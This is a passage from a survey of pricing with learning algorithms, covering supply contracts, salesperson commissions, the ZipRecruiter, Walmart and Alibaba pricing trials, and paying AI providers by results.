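| 9 | 30 | 210 | 10 | 70 |

A supplier who tested these prices in week six would choose 9, which eventually becomes the worst of the three. The best price in the long run is 6, which earns 160. Profit can also change abruptly with price. Raising the price from 7.99 to 8.01 cuts the current order from 35 to 30 and the profit from 210 to 180.

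Zhao, Zhu and Haskell (2022), in *Learning to Price Supply Chain Contracts against a Learning Retailer*, treat this as pricing in a market that changes over time. They measure the total change in the demand distribution on which the shop bases its orders. If the shop uses its raw record, as in the example, week n + 1 changes its estimated probability of selling out at any stock level by at most 1/(n + 1). The changes over T weeks therefore add up to at most about ln T, which is small enough for the supplier to adapt. The supplier needs to know only the possible range of demand, not the shop's data or learning method.

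The benchmark is a supplier who knows everything the shop knows and can predict each order. The learning supplier's regret against this benchmark grows more slowly than T for several common ways of estimating demand, including Bayesian methods and methods that plan for the worst plausible distribution. In simulations, the method also did better than general algorithms for changing environments. *Online Learning in Supply-Chain Games* (2022) covers the easier case in which the shop always orders the best quantity, and the supplier's total regret is then of order √T.

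### Paying a salesperson to find out the customer's value

A firm can also leave the learning to its agent. In *Price Delegation with Learning Agents*, a firm pays a salesperson who can work to find out what a customer would pay and then quotes the price. The firm designs the commission in advance and does not learn over time. The firm's problem is that the salesperson may skip the research and guess.

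Suppose the customer's value is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and finding it out costs the salesperson 0.05. A fixed price of 0.5 earns the firm 0.25 on average. A salesperson who knows the value can quote exactly that and bring in 0.5 on average, so the firm could earn at most 0.45 after covering the cost of the research. With a flat commission, the firm has to pay 20% to make the research worthwhile for the salesperson. At that rate, the salesperson earns an average of 0.05 either by doing the research (0.10 in commission less the 0.05 cost) or by quoting the best guess of 0.5.

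A commission that rises more and more steeply with the price does better. For example, a sale at price r could earn the salesperson k/(1 − r), up to some cap on r. A salesperson who guesses a price r makes the sale with probability 1 − r, so every guess up to the cap earns k on average. An informed salesperson sells every time and earns much more from customers with high values. The higher the cap, the smaller k can be.

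| Commission | Highest commission on one sale | Firm's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Flat 20% | 0.20 | 0.400 |
| Rising, capped at a price of 0.9 | 0.22 | 0.428 |
| Rising, capped at a price of 0.99 | 1.09 | 0.439 |
| Rising, capped at a price of 0.999 | 7.24 | 0.443 |

The paper proves a general version of this pattern. Even without negative payments, some contracts bring the firm's profit arbitrarily close to what it could earn by controlling the salesperson's effort and prices directly. Under reasonable assumptions, these contracts are commissions that rise with revenue at an increasing rate, up to a cap. The result extends to several customers and limited stock.

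In the example, the last two commissions exceed the price of the most expensive sales, so a salesperson could profit by secretly buying the product. A firm would probably stop at the 0.9 cap, which closes more than half of the gap between the flat commission and the ideal. In the paper, the contracts also keep performing well after practical adjustments, such as paying the commission as a share of revenue.

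## What experiments and deployed systems have found

Most of the results so far are guarantees that hold when agents behave as a model assumes. Companies have tried some of these ideas on real customers, mainly in online selling. Some assigned customers or products to prices at random, while one only compared sales with the previous month. Several of the best-known figures come from simulations fitted to past data.

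### Ten prices at ZipRecruiter

ZipRecruiter, a website that matches employers with job seekers, charged small employers $99 a month in 2015. *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare* (Dubé and Misra, 2022) reports a month-long randomised trial there. Each of 7,867 employers who reached the payment page for the first time saw one of ten prices, from $19 to $399. The table shows six of them. The last two columns are calculated from the rounded subscription rates, assuming ten groups of equal size.

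| Monthly price | Share who subscribed | Revenue per employer | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| $19 | 36% | $6.80 | $0.30 |
| $99 | 24% | $23.80 | $1.50 |
| $199 | 18% | $35.80 | $2.70 |
| $249 | 17% | $42.30 | $3.30 |
| $299 | 13% | $38.90 | $3.60 |
| $399 | 11% | $43.90 | $4.50 |

In ZipRecruiter's trial, doubling the price from $99 to $199 lost only a quarter of the subscribers, so the old price was much too low. But the trial could not show which high price was best, because the revenues at $249 and $399 differed by about $1.60, well within the margin of error. Detecting a difference that small would take about 40,000 employers at each price, or about ten months of traffic at the same rate.

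Higher prices also drove away more subscribers later. Of the employers who joined at $99, 38% stayed for at least four months, compared with 27% at $249. Ranking the prices by revenue over four months still gave much the same order. ZipRecruiter raised its price to $249 a month after the trial and kept that base price until at least 2021. Dubé and Misra also fitted a demand model to the results and estimated that the best single price was $327.

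### What the test cost

The explore-first method begins by giving every price an equal share of customers, which is expensive. Across the ten groups, ZipRecruiter earned about $27.50 per employer in the first month, slightly more than at the old price but about $15 less than at $249. Over all 7,867 employers, the shortfall was about $117,000.

A bandit algorithm could avoid much of this cost by abandoning bad prices early. Misra, Schwartz and Abernethy (2019), in *Dynamic Online Pricing with Incomplete Information Using Multiarmed Bandit Experiments*, combine a bandit algorithm with the economic principle that demand never rises with price. They report that, in a simulation calibrated to an existing pricing experiment, it increased profits by 43% during the month of testing and by 4% over a year.

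The 43% gain is plausible because it would raise ZipRecruiter's $27.50 to about $39, a little below what the $249 price earned. The 4% yearly gain is also about what one would expect if nearly all of the benefit came during the test, since 43% of one month's profit is 3.6% of a year's. The 4% is therefore the more relevant figure for a seller who tests prices once and then keeps the winner.

*Nonparametric Pricing Bandits Leveraging Informational Externalities to Learn the Demand Curve*, by Weaver, Kumar and Jain, uses simulations to measure how much each economic assumption about demand helps. The simulations start with the UCB rule and *Thompson sampling*, which draws a demand curve at random, favouring curves that are likelier given the data so far, and posts the best price for that curve. They then add the assumption that demand is similar at nearby prices and, finally, that it never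 rises with price. The table shows average profit as a share of the highest possible, over three shapes of demand and 1,000 simulations of each.

| Method | 10 prices, 500 buyers | 10 prices, 2,500 buyers | 100 prices, 500 buyers | 100 prices, 2,500 buyers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCB | 61% | 79% | 39% | 57% |
| Thompson sampling | 74% | 89% | 38% | 62% |
| Thompson sampling, with similar demand at nearby prices | 80% | 90% | 82% | 92% |
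| The same, with demand that never rises | 90% | 95% | 92% | 97% |

The two standard methods do badly with 100 prices because they learn about each price separately. With both assumptions, 100 prices work slightly better than ten, so the seller no longer has to use a coarse grid.

The second assumption helps mainly when the best price is low. With 100 prices and 500 buyers, it raised profit by 45% for the demand curve with a best price of 0.15, but by only 3% and 1% for the curves with best prices of 0.42 and 0.68. An error in the estimated share of buyers who accept matters more at a high price, because the seller multiplies that share by the price. Sellers who ignore the shape of demand therefore waste many offers on high prices that happened to attract a few early buyers. Weaver and colleagues found a similar pattern with a demand curve estimated from streaming service data, where the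 best price was also low.

### Personal prices and what they did to buyers

Dubé and Misra used the first ZipRecruiter trial to predict how each employer would respond to a price. Employers had to describe themselves and the job before they saw a price, and their answers gave the model 133 variables, such as the state, the job category and the benefits. A second randomised trial in October and November 2015 tested the predictions on new employers by comparing the old price, a single price of $249 and personalised prices of up to $499.

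| Price | Employers | Share who subscribed | Revenue per employer | Forecast from the first trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $99 | 1,360 | 23% | $22.57 | $25.50 |
| $249 | 1,430 | 15% | $37.79 | $38.37 |
| Personal, up to $499 | 2,485 | 15% | $41.59 | $41.05 |

The forecasts for the two new policies were almost exactly right. Personal prices earned 84% more than the old price, but four-fifths of that gain came from raising the price to $249 for everyone. Personal prices earned 10% more than the uniform $249 price, with a p-value of 0.069, so the trial gives only moderate evidence that they are better.

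Dubé and Misra also report a model forecast that personal prices without a cap would gain 19% over the best single price. Those prices ran up to $6,292, and about a quarter were above $399, the highest price in the first trial. With the $499 cap, the forecast gain falls to 8%.

The gains from charging customers different prices seem to vary widely between markets. Dubé and Misra cite Shiller's estimate that using demographic data alone to set prices would raise Netflix's profits by 0.8%. They also cite Levitt and colleagues, who found in a large randomised trial at an online gaming company that various nonlinear price schedules had almost no effect on revenue.

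Neither trial could directly measure how much buyers gained or lost, because the value each subscriber places on the service is unknown. Dubé and Misra use their demand model to calculate the change in *consumer surplus*, which is roughly the difference between what the service is worth to buyers and what they pay. The result depends on the pricing that personal prices replace.

| Personal prices | Compared with | Total consumer surplus | Average that favours buyers with little surplus |
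|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | $327 for everyone | −25% | +39% |
| Up to $499 | $327 for everyone | −2% | +49% |
| Up to $499 | $249 for everyone | −11% | +15% |

The last column uses the harmonic mean, which gives much more weight to a gain for a buyer with little surplus than to the same gain for a buyer with a lot. Without a cap, 63% of employers would pay less than $327, and the losses would fall on the minority who value the service most. Employers who got lower prices tended to be smaller, with about 10 employees compared with 20 for the others.

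All of these comparisons use a high single price as the baseline. Dubé and Misra defend this by arguing that ZipRecruiter would eventually have found a higher price. But no employer in the second trial paid less than the $99 ZipRecruiter charged before the research, so personal prices made no buyer better off than the old price did.

An employer could misreport its features to get a lower price, as in the pricing models with strategic buyers. Dubé and Misra think this is unlikely at ZipRecruiter because employers cannot see one another's prices, would find it hard to work out which answers lower the price, and would get less suitable candidates if they answered falsely. They accept that buyers might learn to misreport in the longer run, or in markets where prices are easier to compare.

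### Learning algorithms in live shops

The ZipRecruiter trials used prices fixed in advance. In *Thompson Sampling for Dynamic Pricing*, Ganti, Sustik and colleagues (2018) ran a learning algorithm at Walmart.com for about five weeks.

Walmart's existing system estimated each item's *price elasticity*, the percentage change in demand for a 1% change in price, and set the prices that were best under those estimates. Many items had sold at fewer than five different prices in recent months, so the estimates were poor, an example of the incomplete learning described earlier. The new algorithm instead drew each elasticity at random from its range of plausible values and set prices as if the draw were correct. It updated the ranges every third day.

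The trial covered two groups of products, but the algorithm set the prices of few items in them. Business rules fixed the prices of about two-thirds of the items, including diapers, cereal and anything on promotion. Ganti and colleagues also excluded items with low forecast demand. The table compares results for items that spent at least five days under the algorithm with the same items' average revenue in the 30 days before the trial.

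| | Larger group | Smaller group |
|---|---|---|
| Items in the group | 19,000 | 5,000 |
| Items under the algorithm at a time | About 25 | About 150 |
| Items in the comparison | 82 | 371 |
| Change in revenue per item, on days under the algorithm | −14.19 | +1.92 |
| Change in revenue per item, over the whole trial | −9.65 | +1.58 |

The gains in the smaller group were statistically significant on both measures. The loss in the larger group was significant only on the first. Ganti and colleagues suggest that the algorithm did badly there because it controlled only 0.4% of the prices the system was optimising, compared with 10% in the smaller group. The system may also have given up revenue on the test items to earn more on the others.

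The trial had no randomised control group, so seasonal changes or promotions elsewhere in the shop could explain part of either result. The shop also used the algorithm for an item only on days when the item's forecast demand was high enough, which probably favours the algorithm in the comparison. The trial shows that a large shop can run such an algorithm, but it is weak evidence that doing so raises revenue.

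*Context-Based Dynamic Pricing with Online Clustering* (2019) describes a pricing algorithm for products that sell too rarely to provide much data on their own. The algorithm pools data from products with similar demand. In a trial at Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, the researchers picked 390 slow-selling products on Tmall Supermarket, randomly chose 40 for the algorithm and left the rest under the company's usual pricing. Revenue per customer rose more for the 40 products than for the others on 26 of 30 days.

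If the two groups were equally likely to be ahead on any given day, a result like this would be very rare. But the same 40 products were in the test every day, so an unrelated rise in demand for a few of them could have put their group ahead for most of the month.

### When test prices take sales from each other

Randomising products also creates a bias that more data cannot remove. *Price Experimentation* (Dhaouadi, Johari and colleagues, 2023) studies the case where a shop raises some prices and customers switch to similar items still at the old price. The test then makes the price rise look worse than it would be if the shop applied it everywhere.

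The example of the red and blue mugs from the assortment section shows how large the error can be. Suppose that, of every 100 customers, 60 would buy a mug at a price of 10, 54 at 12 and 62 at 8, and nobody cares about the colour.

| Price of red mug | Price of blue mug | Red mugs sold | Blue mugs sold | Total revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 30 | 30 | 600 |
| 12 | 10 | 0 | 60 | 600 |
| 12 | 12 | 27 | 27 | 648 |
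| 8 | 10 | 62 | 0 | 496 |

Charging 12 for both mugs would raise revenue by 8%, but a test that raises only the red mug's price to 12 shows its sales falling to zero. Cutting only the red mug's price to 8 looks successful in a test because that mug's revenue rises from 300 to 496, but the shop's total revenue falls by 17%.

The Alibaba trial may overstate the gain in revenue. The algorithm raised revenue by attracting more demand to its 40 products, and some of those customers might otherwise have bought one of the other 350. The ZipRecruiter trials probably avoided this problem because the company sold the participating employers a single service, had room for more subscribers and did not publish its prices.

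### Choosing products at Alibaba

Feldman, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Customer Choice Models versus Machine Learning*, compared two ways of choosing which products to show Alibaba's customers. Each customer who received a discount coupon saw six products it applied to. Alibaba's system used machine learning to predict the chance that the customer would buy each product, multiplied that chance by the revenue from a sale and showed the six with the highest scores. The alternative fitted the multinomial logit model to past sales and chose the set of six that would earn the most together.

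Alibaba's method ignores the effect of one product on another. Suppose a shop has room for two of these three products. Each product's score is its price times its chance of selling when shown alone.

| Product | Price | Attraction | Score alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 | 5.0 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 3.2 |
| C | 9 | 0.5 | 3.0 |

Ranking by score picks A and B, which earn 4.33 per customer under the logit model. Showing A and C earns 5.80, because the cheap and popular B no longer takes sales from A.

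Feldman and colleagues ran two large randomised experiments in 2018.

| | March | September |
|---|---|---|
| Length | One week | Five days |
| Customers | More than 5 million | More than 3 million |
| Information used by both methods | The 25 most predictive features | All available features |
| Extra revenue per visit from the logit method | 28% | 3.37% |

In the March experiment, the machine-learning system predicted purchases far more accurately but earned less. The published version of the study, *Customer Choice Models vs. Machine Learning*, reports 10,421,649 visits in that experiment.

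The September result is the better guide to what a company would gain, because in March Alibaba's system could use only 25 of its thousands of features, which took away its main advantage. The September gain of 3.37% over the full system is much smaller, but still valuable for a company of Alibaba's size. The logit method did best for sellers whose customers usually buy a single item, which is what the model assumes.

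Both methods learned from past sales data without experimenting on customers. The trials therefore support using a choice model, as the assortment algorithms do, but they did not test how well those algorithms explore.

*Doubly High-Dimensional Contextual Bandits* (Cai, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports much larger gains from a bandit algorithm that chooses products and prices together. It reports at least three times the revenue or profit in each of two case studies, one of a large instant-noodle company and one of a manicure start-up. Both were simulations built on the companies' data, so no customer responded to the algorithm's choices.

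Their model predicts revenue directly, without describing individual choices. Its inputs are one list of numbers describing the products and prices and another describing the circumstances, such as the season and location. With 100 numbers in the first list and 50 in the second, there are 5,000 possible interactions to learn. The algorithm assumes that a few hidden factors, such as a taste for certain flavours, explain most of them. With three factors, it has to learn only about 440 numbers.

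The live trials found no gain close to threefold except where the original price was clearly wrong, and even ZipRecruiter's revenue rose by only 84%. Rawat also notes that the successes of reinforcement learning, which includes bandit algorithms, depend on accurate simulators. The instant-noodle figure is therefore better evidence that the method can handle many products at once than of how much a company would earn.

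### What buyers and managers do that the models leave out

Real buyers compare a price with prices they remember as well as with the value of the good, which is the only comparison in the standard model. Weaver and colleagues assume that price tests leave buyers' expectations unchanged, which they call a typical assumption in field experiments. But they also cite a warning that such tests can confuse customers or change what they expect to pay.

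A price test can change the demand it is meant to measure, especially in shops with regular customers. Suppose a shop normally charges 10 for coffee and tests a price of 8 for a month. Customers who get used to 8 may then refuse to pay 10, even if they paid it happily before. At Walmart, 20% to 30% of the items under the algorithm changed price on a typical day, but the trial was too short to show whether customers came to expect lower prices.

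Buyers also give extra weight to the first digit of a price, so a rise from $1.99 to $2.00 seems larger than one cent. Demand therefore drops suddenly at round numbers, which breaks the assumption that nearby prices have similar demand. Weaver and colleagues' algorithm still did better than the alternatives in simulations with such drops. If the effect is strong, they suggest testing only prices just below round numbers, which also leaves fewer prices to learn about.

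Managers' fear of a bad reaction limits many experiments before they start. ZipRecruiter's managers capped personalized prices at $499, partly because higher prices might damage goodwill. They chose $249 over the model's best price partly because rivals charged similar amounts. Dubé and Misra note that Amazon committed to a pricing policy that does not discriminate between customers, and that a 2015 White House report largely warned that personalized pricing could harm consumers.

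Managers may also overrule an algorithm once it is running. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues find that such interventions in algorithmic pricing can reduce profits, especially when a forecast made beforehand predicts a poor result. The interventions varied widely in quality. A manager may know something that is not in the data, such as a coming promotion, so a sensible compromise is to let staff change prices but warn them when the forecast is poor.

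The law mainly restricts the use of personal data, so it affects personal prices more than it affects tests that assign prices at random. Dubé and Misra note that the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation requires firms to explain clearly how they use customers' data, and that it may also require customers' consent to personal prices and limit the information firms can use to set them. California's Consumer Privacy Act of 2018 has similar clauses.

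Rules that ban the use of certain data can leave buyers worse off. Dubé and Misra recalculated ZipRecruiter's personal prices with different parts of the employers' information removed. Every version gave buyers less total surplus than the best single price, and some versions with less information gave them less than the version with all of it. In the same calculations, a price cap like the one ZipRecruiter's managers chose recovered most of the buyers' loss.

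### Paying an AI system by results

The trials above are all about selling, but hidden effort is also becoming a practical problem for companies that buy work from AI systems. Dütting and colleagues give the example of a brand that uses an AI agent to write marketing material. They suggest paying for results such as profit or audience engagement, instead of the subscription or fee per *token* (a short piece of text) that AI providers usually charge.

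The buyer sees the text but may not see how much computing went into it, so this is a hidden-action problem. Suppose a provider can use a cheap model, which costs it 1 cent per text and produces a good text half the time, or a better model, which costs 4 cents and succeeds nine times in ten. A good text is worth 20 cents to the buyer. Under a fixed fee, the provider saves 3 cents by using the cheap model. A fee per token also rewards the provider for writing more than necessary.

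If the brand pays only for good texts, the provider chooses the better model when the payment w satisfies

0.9w − 4 ≥ 0.5w − 1,

which means that w is at least 7.5 cents. The brand then pays 6.75 cents per text on average and gains 11.25. With a fixed fee of 1 cent, it would get the cheap model and gain 9.

The brand also needs a way to judge whether a text is good. If the test it uses passes 90% of good texts and 10% of bad ones, a text from the better model passes 82% of the time and one from the cheap model 50%. The brand must pay about 9.4 cents for each pass, and its gain falls to 10.3 cents. With a less accurate test, which passes 80% of good texts and 20% of bad ones, the gain falls to about 8.7 cents, and the brand would do better to pay the fixed fee and accept the cheap model.
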